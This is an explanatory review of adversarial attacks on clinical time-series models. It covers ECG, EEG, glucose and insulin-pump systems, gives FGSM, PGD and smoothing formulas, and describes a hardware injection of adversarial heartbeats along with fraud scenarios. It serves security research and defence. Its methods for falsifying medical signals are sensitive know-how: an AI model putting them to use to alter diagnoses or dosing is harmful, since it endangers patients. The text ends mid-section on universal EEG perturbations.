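# Adversarial attacks on clinical time series and forecasting models

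## Clinical time-series models and the points where an attacker can interfere

A clinical time series is a sequence of measurements that a device takes from one patient over time, such as the heart's voltage several hundred times a second or the glucose level every five minutes. Machine-learning models now process many of these recordings to classify them by diagnosis, raise alarms, forecast the next values or calculate drug doses. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input or training data that makes the model err. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early attacks on spam filters to 2004 and a general method for attacking neural networks to 2013. Researchers applied the idea to heart and brain recordings around 2019.

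Nearly all the evidence on these attacks comes from the laboratory. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, point out that real attacks that falsify measurements from connected medical devices are uncommon, and that staging one in a clinic would be unsafe. Researchers therefore alter stored recordings or use simulated patients.

### The recordings and what models do with them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin, and models usually classify the recording. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used 8,528 public recordings of 9 to 60 seconds each. Its network sorted them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm, or noise, with an accuracy of 0.88 on the three heart-rhythm classes. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration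 (FDA) cleared a new version of the software behind AliveCor's handheld ECG that covers 39 determinations, according to DAIC's *AliveCor's ECG System Receives FDA Approval* (2026). The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database also lists software from Anumana that flags a weakly pumping heart from an ECG.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's voltage, usually from the scalp. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes two uses. EEG spellers let people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who may have no other way to communicate, pick out letters on a screen. Responsive neurostimulation uses electrodes inside the skull to detect the electrical pattern that precedes a seizure, then delivers a pulse to stop it.

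A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that reports glucose every few minutes. Diabetes apps forecast glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead and suggest an insulin dose from the forecast (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*). One FDA-cleared product, the d-Nav System, predicts the dose directly. In automated insulin delivery (AID), the algorithm also controls the pump. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes a loop in which a CGM measures glucose, a control algorithm calculates the insulin, and a pump delivers it under the skin.

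Bedside monitors track vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, mainly to raise alarms. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins cite false-alarm rates of up to 86% in intensive care, so an attacker's false alarm would arrive among many that had ordinary causes.

### From the sensor to the pump

Elnawawy and colleagues mapped the route of a glucose reading through a home diabetes system, which shows where an attacker could interfere. The route starts at the sensor. Some commercial glucose meters have had firmware flaws that would let an attacker change the readings they send, and electromagnetic radiation can disturb the measurement itself. However, *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) notes that earlier attacks on ECG classifiers had only been simulated in software, and that noise makes it difficult to inject a precise perturbation (the change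 an attacker adds) into a real sensor.

The reading then travels by Bluetooth to a phone. An attacker who intercepts this link can read every value and pass on different ones. Wu and colleagues cite research in which a man-in-the-middle tool did this to a consumer EEG headset. *ROAST* (2026), a study of defenses for health-monitoring models, assumes an attacker with write access somewhere along this path, through either the radio protocol or malware on a device in between.

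The phone stores meal times, carbohydrates, and the last insulin dose. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that read access to this data becomes serious when combined with write access to the glucose meter, because the attacker can then choose false readings that fit what the patient has eaten and injected. A manufacturer who rates the risk of each device separately would miss this combined risk.

Data from hospital equipment takes a similar route, from the bedside sensor through a gateway and a central station to the patient record. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins distinguish attackers by how many signals they control. The ECG and the optical pulse signal from a finger clip normally agree because the same heart drives both. An attacker who controls only the finger clip's signal breaks that agreement, while one who controls the gateway can preserve it by altering both signals together.

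Software on the server cleans the signal before passing it to the model, which can weaken perturbations added earlier. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, for instance, filter their ECGs to keep only frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz, which would remove much of any perturbation outside that band. Wu and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment on EEG classifiers in which the researchers inserted their perturbation after cleaning, so it reached the model intact. An attacker who can do this is in a better position than one who can only tamper with a radio link. An intruder on the server might also copy the model's parameters or change stored recordings that will later be used as training data.

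An attacker can sometimes interfere without altering the signal. *ConformalShift* (2026) describes an attack on ECG monitoring systems that keep adapting as delayed feedback arrives. The attacker changes only the order of genuine earlier heart events, leaving every waveform and verified label unchanged. This is enough to suppress what the paper calls ventricular rescue events, which concern the heart's lower chambers.

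The last stage is the command to the pump, or the advice to a person. *GlucOS* (2024), a security design for automated insulin delivery, was tested on an insulin pump attached to a stuffed animal. Researchers altered the pump's control software so that it added, dropped and changed insulin commands, and their safeguard detected every manipulation. A person is less dependable at catching such errors. Elnawawy and colleagues note that healthy and sick readings vary widely between patients, that emergency staff may have no patient history to compare against, and that many people use glucose apps at home with no clinician watching.

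Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, observe that patients or hospitals often connect the parts of this chain themselves, after purchase and without security training. One diabetes app that Elnawawy and colleagues examined works with nine CGM models from several makers. Hallajiyan and colleagues' tool therefore treats every connected component as a possible entry point for false data.

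### Types of attack and levels of access

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the training data. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the model's later input.

Evasion looks like the more immediate threat to medical devices. Elnawawy and colleagues studied 20 FDA-authorized products and found published evasion attacks on the type of algorithm used in most of them, but training-time attacks on the type used in only a few. Evasion also requires altering fewer inputs. These findings show only a possible risk, since the researchers did not attack the products and had to guess the algorithm in several cases. Poisoning becomes more plausible when a manufacturer periodically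 retrains a model on recent patient data, because anyone who controls a shared hospital sensor for long enough then influences the training set.

Access describes what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker has some of the training data. A black-box attacker can train a surrogate model on the target's outputs and use it to build a perturbation that may also fool the target. White-box access is a strong assumption for a commercial device, but NIST explains that testing under it shows how a system performs in the worst case.

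### Budget, FGSM and PGD

Write a recording as x, a list of n samples, and its true label as y. The model's parameters are θ, and the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a list of n numbers, and tries to raise the loss. With no limit on δ this would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the whole recording. Researchers therefore set a budget, ε (epsilon), on the size of δ. Two measures of size are common:

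L-infinity: the largest single change, max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

L2: the root of the summed squares, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε

A change of 0.01 to each of 9,000 samples has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.95, so a perturbation budget is hard to interpret without its norm and units.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, spends an L-infinity budget in one step:

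x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each sample, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every sample by the full ε in that direction. Computing the gradient requires white-box access or a surrogate model.

One large step can overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

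xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here t counts the steps, and Π, the projection, moves any sample outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image classifiers from up to 100,000 random starting points around a single image and repeatedly reached similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. That result made PGD a standard test, though it does not rule out rarer and more damaging perturbations that gradient-based attacks do not find.

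Both formulas push the model away from the right answer without targeting a specific wrong one. To force a specific wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead. For a forecasting model, the loss is the forecast error.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple detector multiplies each ECG sample by its own fixed weight, adds up the results, and reports atrial fibrillation when the total is above zero. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and a 30-second recording at 300 samples a second has 9,000 samples.

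The attacker may move each sample by up to 0.01. The most damaging change is to raise every sample that has a positive weight and lower every sample that has a negative one. Each sample then adds 0.01 times the size of its weight to the score, which is 0.0001 on average, or 0.9 over 9,000 samples. A recording that scored −0.5 now scores +0.4, and the detector reports atrial fibrillation.

In the general form given by Goodfellow and colleagues, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of samples. The shift grows with the length of the recording, even though no sample changes by more than ε. With only one second of the same ECG, the score would shift by just 0.03. For a linear model of this kind, FGSM finds exactly this worst-case perturbation.

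Random changes of the same size do far less, because they mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each sample goes up or down, the typical shift is about 0.0095, roughly 95 times smaller than 0.9. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to flip a linear classifier, random noise must be larger than the smallest worst-case change by a factor of about the square root of the number of samples, which is about 95 for 9,000 samples. They extended the rule to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary between classes curves only gently.

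This arithmetic may not explain the failures of real neural networks, because a network is not a single weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions fell in different linear regions of the networks tested, and that the networks were more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This contradicts the claim that networks fail because they behave linearly, but not the weaker point that small changes can accumulate, which the example still shows.

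### Adversarial examples, false data and noise

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a particular model gets it wrong, although its true label has not changed. A person looking at it would normally still give the right answer. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested models that check each insulin command for safety. A very small FGSM change to the input switched one classification from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence to "safe" with 99.98% confidence.

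False data injection replaces true readings with invented ones, and it needs no learned model. In the simulations for *KnowSafe* (2023), the attacker repeated an old glucose reading, added or subtracted a fixed amount, or substituted an extreme value. Such data would mislead a nurse or a simple threshold alarm just as well. Hasan, Islam and Hossain (2026) found in *DSTAN-Med* that the mildest injections into signals from wearable sensors were hard to tell from the body's ordinary variation.

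Noise can also arise without an attacker, when a patient moves, a lead comes loose or a sensor drifts, and it can still degrade a model's performance. Zhou and colleagues also added random noise to their sensor data. On one simulator, a recurrent network's F1 score, a combined measure of missed hazards and false alarms, fell by 36.8%, while a simpler network's fell by 9.1%.

An attack on glucose data can both use adversarial examples and falsify the data. A cardiologist can still see the patient's rhythm in a slightly altered ECG, but anyone shown a glucose reading of 200 in place of 80 would think the patient's glucose was high, because they have only the number to go on. Elnawawy and colleagues call their attack on a glucose forecaster an evasion attack, and it uses the forecaster's behavior to choose the false values. It also falsifies the data, because it pushes low or normal readings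 into the high range.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins distinguish genuine clinical events from attacks by whether a change in the patient's state caused the change in the measurements. This is difficult to determine from the signal alone. They trained a classifier to separate attacks, sensor faults and genuine events, and it recognized attacks very well. However, it correctly identified only two of 92 recordings of genuine events and labeled 71 as attacks.

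## Altering an ECG so that a classifier misreads it

Researchers took PGD from work on images and applied it to ECGs, where it left marks on the trace that a physician could see. Much of the later ECG research aims to remove those marks, and a smaller part aims to add a perturbation to the signal of a living patient. The main attacks described here date from 2019 to 2021, and the classifiers they fooled date from 2017 and 2018.

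### Why PGD leaves square waves

On an ECG, each heartbeat starts with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers contract. A tall, narrow spike, the QRS complex, follows as the lower chambers contract, and then a broader bump, the T wave, as they recover. The line is nearly flat between beats.

PGD ignores the shape of the heartbeat. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every sample up or down by the same amount. Han and colleagues allowed each sample to change by at most 10 units and moved it 1 unit per step. A sample whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there, so many samples end at +10 or −10. The perturbation is flat where neighboring samples share a sign and jumps by up to 20 units where the sign flips. This adds a square wave to the ECG, a pattern that no heart produces.

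The jumps an attack adds to an ECG are small but visible, because people notice small changes more readily in a line than in a shade of gray. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives the usual limit in such attacks as 10 microvolts, while a QRS spike often measures around 1,000. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) plots two lists of numbers that differ by a few changes of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, both as curves and as gray-scale images. The difference is much more prominent in the curves. An L-infinity budget limits how far each sample moves, but it puts no separate limit on how sharply one sample differs from the next.

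### Smoothing the perturbation

Han and colleagues dealt with this by building smoothness into the perturbation itself. The attacker no longer changes the recording x directly. Instead the attacker adjusts a raw list of numbers u, as long as the recording, and adds a smoothed version of it:

x′(u) = x + (1/5) Σᵢ u ∗ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each number in u with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a list of s weights that follow a bell curve. A neighbor d samples away gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), and the weights sum to one. Convolution barely changes u when σ is small and approaches an unweighted average as σ grows very large. The researchers averaged the results of five kernels, with 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 weights and σ values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. At 300 samples a second, the widest kernel covers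 63 milliseconds, somewhat shorter than a normal QRS complex.

PGD then runs on u:

uᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(uᵗ + α · sign(∇ᵤL(θ, x′(uᵗ), y)))

Clip keeps every entry of u between −ε and ε. The smoothed perturbation stays within the same budget because each of its entries is an average of numbers in that range. Han and colleagues started u from the result of ordinary PGD and then ran this second search.

A small kernel with the weights (¼, ½, ¼) makes the effect easy to follow. The table gives its output for four repeating patterns.

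| Raw pattern | After smoothing |
|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | +½, +½, −½, −½ |
| +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | +½, +1, +1, +½, −½, −1, −1, −½ |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 |

In the first row, each +1 contributes ½ and its two neighbors contribute −¼ each, so they sum to zero. The constant pattern is unchanged. In the third row, the plateaus remain but their edges become slopes. The five kernels that Han and colleagues used have the same effect at the scale of a heartbeat. They shrink a pattern that alternates at every sample to about 4% of its size but keep about four fifths of a wave that repeats ten times a second.

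An attacker therefore has to find slow changes that raise the loss, and smoothing a finished perturbation is a poor way to find them. Consider again a detector that multiplies each of 9,000 samples by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose its weights alternate between 0.03 and −0.01 and the budget is 0.01. FGSM follows the signs of the weights and moves the score by 1.8. Its perturbation alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, so smoothing removes it and leaves the score unchanged.

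If the attacker includes the smoothing in the search, the kernel also smooths the gradient. The detector's weights, which alternate between 0.03 and −0.01, all become 0.01 after smoothing (for example, −¼ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.03 − ¼ × 0.01). The attacker therefore raises every sample by 0.01. The kernel leaves this constant change unaltered, and the score moves by 0.9, half as much as it would without smoothing. If the weights alternated between 0.01 and −0.01, the smoothed weights would all be zero and the attack would have no effect. The attack works on real networks only to the extent that they react to slow changes in the signal.

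Jia and Liao also compared smoothing during the search with filtering afterward for universal perturbations, each of which has to work on many recordings. The two methods had nearly the same success rate on the network used to build the perturbations. On a different network, perturbations smoothed during the search succeeded 58.1% of the time, and those filtered afterward succeeded 16.6% of the time.

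### How often the network failed, and how often clinicians noticed

Han and colleagues had white-box access to the model they attacked, a 13-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters along the signal. Its design had won the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, a public ECG classification contest. The researchers trained the network on 90% of the contest's 8,528 recordings and kept 10% for testing. These were single-lead ECGs, which record the heart from one angle, as a smartwatch does.

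The attack made the network misread 74% of the test ECGs it had originally read correctly. In one published example, the network's answer changed from atrial fibrillation to a normal rhythm, both with 100% confidence. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attack succeeded only if the network answered "normal", while for all others any wrong answer counted. Normal recordings made up about 60% of the data and atrial fibrillation only 9%, so the combined 74% mostly reflects the easier goal and is weaker evidence of how often an attacker could hide a real arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm).

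To check that the altered ECGs still showed the original rhythm, the researchers showed 250 pairs of original and altered ECGs to two clinicians, a general medicine specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical system. They asked whether both recordings in each pair belonged to the same class, and the clinicians said yes for an average of 246.5 pairs (98.6%).

In a second test, the clinicians tried to pick out the altered recording in each pair. They were right for 95% of 100 pairs made with ordinary PGD and 62% of 100 pairs made with the smooth attack, where guessing would give 50%. Han and colleagues describe the smooth examples as indistinguishable from the originals, which goes a little too far. The heart specialist got 65 of 100 right, a score that guessing would reach fewer than once in 500 tries. However, the clinicians knew that one recording in each pair was altered and could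 compare the two, whereas someone reading a single ECG in a clinic has no original to compare it with. Only two clinicians took part, which is a very small sample.

Han and colleagues suggest that people resist these perturbations because they read coarse features, such as the time between beats and the shape of the P wave, which small changes barely affect.

They also tested whether such perturbations are rare. They added random noise to one adversarial example, smoothed it and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misread all 1,000 results. It also misread recordings made by joining the left half of one altered recording to the right half of another at a point where the two lines crossed. Adding noise could still produce adversarial examples for 87.6% of the test recordings on which the attack had worked, so an attacker does not need to reproduce one exact waveform. The test was mild,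 though, because the noise had a standard deviation of 5 units, which smoothing with these kernels reduces to about 1.5, against a perturbation budget of 10. Interference on a real sensor can be much larger, and later filtering may remove the attacker's signal.

*Nature Medicine* published a version of the work in 2020. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would find the attack difficult to repeat on data from a real device, but they still wanted regulators to have ECG software tested for such weaknesses before approving it for public use.

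Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, used the method to attack a classifier of 12-lead ECGs, the standard hospital recording, and lowered its F1 score from 0.796 to 0.532. Smoothing the input before classification raised the score only to 0.541. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses the same smoothing defensively, to make training examples for a model that reads children's ECGs.

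### Editing a stored recording

Chen and colleagues distinguished two situations that the earlier work had not. In the first, the attacker can edit a recording after the device has made it. Their examples are a cardiologist who alters patients' ECGs to get past an insurer's automated checks, and a hacker who intercepts recordings on their way from a home monitor to a diagnosis service in the cloud. In the second, the attacker has to disturb the signal while the device is recording it.

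An attacker who can edit the file could swap in another patient's ECG instead of perturbing the original. Chen and colleagues argue that a system that compares a new recording with the patient's older ones would detect the swap, because ECGs are often as individual as fingerprints. A small perturbation leaves the individual features in place. This argument holds only if the system makes that comparison, since otherwise swapping is easier than any adversarial attack.

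For editing a stored recording, they turned the method of Han and colleagues around. Han and colleagues fixed a budget and raised the loss as far as it would go. Chen and colleagues fixed the outcome, a particular wrong diagnosis, and looked for the least noticeable change that produced it. In simplified form, they minimized

D(x, x′) + c · g(x′)

where D measures how different the altered recording looks, g falls to zero once the network gives the chosen diagnosis, and c sets the balance between the two. For D they used a measure of smoothness, the variance of the differences between neighboring samples of the perturbation:

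D = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

Among the toy patterns, the alternating series jumps by 2 at every sample and scores 4 on the smoothness measure, the series +1, +1, −1, −1 scores 2, and a constant scores 0. Chen and colleagues treat a score of zero as a constant shift that leaves the shape of the ECG unchanged, but a steady ramp also scores zero because the differences between its successive samples are all equal. The measure therefore does not penalize slow, even drift. The team had first considered dynamic time warping, which matches two curves by stretching them in time and agrees better with human judgments than sample-by-sample distance. Time warping took about 12 seconds per search step on their computers, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness measure.

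They attacked an open-source copy of a well-known 34-layer network, working on the same PhysioNet recordings. They had white-box access and used only ECGs that the network already read correctly. For 1,300 of these, they tried to force each of the three wrong answers in turn. With the smoothness measure, the attack succeeded every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of true and false diagnosis, and 99.72% of the time in the twelfth. With plain L2 distance, the lowest rate was 95%. These rates are not comparable with the 74% of Han and colleagues, because this search had no fixed budget and could make the perturbation as large as needed.

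Chen and colleagues then asked 57 online workers without medical training which of two altered ECGs looked closer to the original. The workers chose the smooth version over the L2 version in 81% of cases. Three cardiologists also classified a shuffled set of 12 original and 36 altered ECGs. Each gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original, and they attributed the small disturbances to possible instrument noise. One likely reason the diagnoses matched is that most of the changes fell in the low parts of the trace, while the cardiologists judged the rhythm by the distance between the peaks.

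The cardiologists were just as accurate on the L2 versions, even though these had runs of small extra peaks that almost never occur in a heart rhythm. A doctor can read the rhythm correctly and still see that something is wrong with the trace, so agreement on the diagnosis is a weaker test of whether an alteration is noticeable than the one Han and colleagues used, which asked clinicians to find the altered recording.

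### Disturbing a live recording

A perturbation that the attacker adds while the device is recording faces difficulties that a file editor avoids. Chen and colleagues listed four:

- The attacker does not know exactly when the recording starts, so the perturbation lands at an unpredictable point in time.
- ECG devices filter their signal and may remove part of the perturbation.
- The attacker has to be near the patient, and a longer disturbance carries a greater risk of discovery.
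- The patient's ECG does not exist yet, so the attacker has to prepare the perturbation on other recordings.

To handle the first difficulty, the researchers used expectation over transformation, a technique from research on attacks that must work in the physical world. Each step of the search shifts the recording by random amounts and improves the perturbation's average result over all the shifts. For the second, they removed the frequencies that the device would filter out anyway, so that the search changed only the frequencies that would remain. They also set a minimum size for the change as well as a maximum, because a perturbation with some margin is more likely to work on new recordings.

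The attack was tested in software on stored ECGs. Each perturbation was built from one recording, filtered, and added to 100 randomly chosen recordings of the same rhythm at 200 random time shifts. The success rate was between 97% and 100% for every combination of true and false diagnosis.

Several conditions of the test favored the attacker. The filters removed only slow drift below 0.05 Hz and power-supply hum at 50 or 60 Hz, whereas Ugwuabonyi and Perkins keep only 0.5 to 40 Hz. The researchers tested each perturbation only on recordings with the rhythm it was built for, so a real attacker would need to know the patient's rhythm. The cardiologists had judged only the edited recordings, so nobody tested whether the larger perturbations for live use would look suspicious.

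The first results also used perturbations that covered a full 30 seconds. When Chen and colleagues shortened them in stages to 5 seconds, success fell sharply for most combinations. It fell least when the false diagnosis was "other rhythm", perhaps because that class is so varied that almost any disturbance can resemble a signal in it. It also fell more slowly for false atrial fibrillation than for the remaining targets, possibly because a classifier labels a whole recording as atrial fibrillation when it finds the arrhythmia in any part.

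Chen and colleagues did not test the attack on a physical device because they had no patient simulator, which imitates a heart's signal. They cite a 2013 experiment in which other researchers used electromagnetic interference to corrupt the readings of cardiac devices. Those researchers did not design the interference to fool a classifier, so neither study demonstrated the complete live attack.

### Adversarial beats on a volunteer

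In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues combined a crafted perturbation with real hardware. They attacked a different kind of classifier, which cuts the ECG into single heartbeats and assigns each one to a class. The relevant classes are normal beats, premature beats that begin above the lower chambers (supraventricular) and premature beats that begin in the lower chambers (ventricular).

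Beat-by-beat analysis adds another obstacle for the attacker, because the software first has to find the heartbeats and can detect a large disturbance as an extra beat, with unpredictable results. The researchers therefore designed an "adversarial beat", a short waveform that fits within one heartbeat. They searched for a waveform that would push beats of any class toward the chosen wrong class, wherever it landed within the beat. The search penalized frequencies outside 0.5 to 50 Hz, the range that the software's filter keeps. They then lowered the permitted height of the waveform step by step until the attack stopped working well enough.

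In software, the waveform aimed at the supraventricular class succeeded 65.4% of the time, and the one aimed at the ventricular class 56.2%. Both were large, reaching heights of 0.19 and 0.40 on heartbeats scaled to run from 0 to 1. The smooth attack of Han and colleagues, by comparison, limits its changes to around 1% of a typical QRS spike.

For the hardware test, the researchers recorded one healthy volunteer's ECG, with consent. A device wired between the electrode and the classifier's recorder added the adversarial beats to the volunteer's signal. The researchers ran ten two-minute trials with each of the two waveforms, adding it 40 times per trial, and ten with no injection. The classifier should have labeled every beat normal.

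| Average beats per trial | Normal | Supraventricular | Ventricular | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 138.6 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Aimed at supraventricular | 124.2 | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Aimed at ventricular | 112.6 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The classifier mislabeled 11.6 beats per trial without any attack. The supraventricular waveform added about five more, and the ventricular waveform produced about three ventricular beats. The researchers report these as 3 to 5 successes in 40 attempts, a rate of roughly 8% to 12%, which is far below the rates in software.

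The reported count includes only beats that landed in the intended class. The ventricular waveform also raised the number of false supraventricular beats from 11.6 to 44.9. The attack mostly failed to force one particular diagnosis, but it was much better at making a healthy heart look irregular than the reported figure suggests. Some of the extra beats may not be real heartbeats. The software counted about 161 beats per trial under this attack and about 150 without it, which could be due to falsely detected beats or a faster pulse.

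The researchers blame the gap between software and hardware partly on noise and partly on timing. Their device adjusted the length of each waveform to the average spacing of recent heartbeats, which never exactly matches the spacing of the next one. A waveform that lands on a tall peak also changes the height of the whole beat, so the classifier receives a signal that the search did not cover.

Five false beats in two minutes would matter more to a patient if they came in a row. Single premature beats are usually harmless, but the researchers note that three or four in a row can point to a serious problem. They argue that a fraudulent doctor would need only an occasional such run to justify extra treatment. With the supraventricular waveform, which had a 12% success rate, an attempt to falsify three chosen beats in a row would work about once in 580 tries, if each injection succeeds or fails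 independently. Runs would be more common with the ventricular waveform, which caused many more false supraventricular beats.

A longer version of the study has since passed peer review. It appears in the January 2026 issue of *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems* as *Adversarial Beats: Feasibility Study of Spoofed Arrhythmia in Automated Electrocardiogram Diagnosis*, according to Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* The success rates above come from the 2021 version and apply to a classifier design from 2018.

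### What these experiments assume about access

An attacker can edit a stored ECG without contact with the patient, but needs permission to change the file or a way to intercept it. The attacks in these experiments also require the classifier's parameters. File access and the parameters are both hard for an outsider to get. In the fraud that Chen and colleagues describe, the cardiologist who submits the recording already controls it, but would still need knowledge of the insurer's model. Chen and colleagues studied only white-box attacks, so their near-perfect success rates do not predict how well such a fraud would work against a model that the attacker cannot inspect.

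The hardware attack requires someone to put a device into the patient's recording equipment, and Ono and colleagues considered who could do this. Patients have the equipment at home and might want to hide an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment. Hospital staff maintain the equipment and could fake an arrhythmia to bill for more care. Manufacturers have the most complete access, while insurers and pharmacies would need a partner. The researchers consider hospital staff the most likely attackers, because only they might plausibly have both the device and inside knowledge of the classifier. No trial tested whether a patient could hide a real arrhythmia, since all of them tried to make a healthy heart look ill.

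The attack also assumes that nobody looks at the trace. Ono and colleagues admit that the injected beats leave prominent noise, which could make a specialist who saw the ECG suspicious. They give this as another reason to suspect hospital staff, who would often be the ones looking. Their scenario fits a future service in which software reads recordings from wearable devices and doctors receive only the results.

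Han and colleagues proposed a technical guarantee that nobody has changed the data between the recording device and the final analysis. This would prevent the editing of stored files, including the insurance fraud if the doctor cannot alter the record before it is sealed. An adversarial beat would still get through because it enters the patient's signal before the device records it.

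## Attacks on EEG models and brain-computer interfaces

Most attacks on EEG models target brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands while the user is still producing the signals. These attacks are harder than editing a stored ECG, where the attacker has the whole recording and plenty of time. Researchers have therefore looked for perturbations that an attacker can prepare in advance. The attacks described here date from 2019 to 2024, and most of the classifiers they fooled are small networks from 2017 and 2018 or older statistical methods.

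### From electrodes to a command

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, list headsets with 1 to 256 electrodes. Software cuts the signal into short stretches called trials, keeps a band of frequencies such as 1 to 40 Hz, and rescales the result. A classifier then assigns each trial to a class, and a controller turns the class into a command, such as typing a letter or moving a wheelchair. A one-second trial from 32 electrodes at 256 samples a second holds 8,192 numbers, nearly as many as a 30-second single-lead ECG, so small changes can add up over about as many values.

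Most of the experiments use three tasks:

- **P300.** The brain's voltage rises about 250 to 500 milliseconds after a rare event that the user is waiting for. The classifier decides whether a trial contains this response.
- **Error-related negativity.** The brain responds differently when feedback shows that the system made a mistake. The classifier separates good feedback from bad.
- **Motor imagery.** The user imagines moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue, and the classifier picks one of the four.

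Only one in six trials in the P300 data contains the response, so a classifier that always predicted "no response" would be right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes. Guessing gives 50% on the first two tasks and 25% on motor imagery. Accuracies below are balanced, except those for spellers.

FGSM and PGD do not suit live EEG recordings because the gradient for the first sample of a trial depends on all the later samples. By the time an attacker can compute the right change to the first sample, the headset has already sent it.

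### A module between preprocessing and the classifier

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, asked whether adversarial examples exist for EEG at all. Their attacker inserts a "jamming module" that perturbs each cleaned trial before it reaches the classifier. FGSM needs the true label, which is unavailable while the interface is running, so the module uses the classifier's prediction instead.

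The study used public recordings of eight people for P300, 16 for error-related negativity and nine for motor imagery. The attack could change the rescaled signal by at most 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.05 for the third, or roughly a tenth and a twentieth of the signal's typical size. With white-box access, it lowered the P300 accuracy of EEGNet, a network with about 1,000 parameters, from 79% to 22%. Random changes of the same size left the accuracy at 79%.

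Neither averaging trials nor using spectrograms as input protected these brain-computer interfaces from attack. Averaging ten P300 trials, a common way to suppress noise, raised EEGNet's accuracy from 72% to 97%, but an attack computed on the averaged trial lowered it to 3%. Another network classified motor imagery from spectrograms, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 21% under attack.

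Zhang and Wu also simulated a black-box attacker who buys a commercial interface and trains a surrogate model on its outputs. On the error-related task, attacks on EEGNet built with a surrogate of the same design lowered accuracy from 76% to 33%, but attacks built with one of a different design lowered it only to 70%.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, object that an attack module that needs the complete trial to compute its perturbation gets it too late to change it. This rules out such an attack on a radio link that carries the samples one by one. It matters less for an attacker inside the software that assembles the trial, because that software holds all the samples before the classifier receives any.

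### One perturbation for every trial

Liu and colleagues' answer was a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes once and adds to each trial as it starts. An earlier method from image research visits the training examples one at a time and adds the smallest further change that flips each one. Liu and colleagues instead adjusted the perturbation δ to work on all training trials together, a method they call total loss minimization. For an attack that accepts any wrong answer, it looks for the δ that minimizes

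average of log p(y | x + δ) + α · C(δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here p(y | x + δ) is the probability the model assigns to the right class, so minimizing its logarithm lowers the model's confidence in that class. C is an optional penalty, for example on the perturbation's overall size, and α sets its weight.

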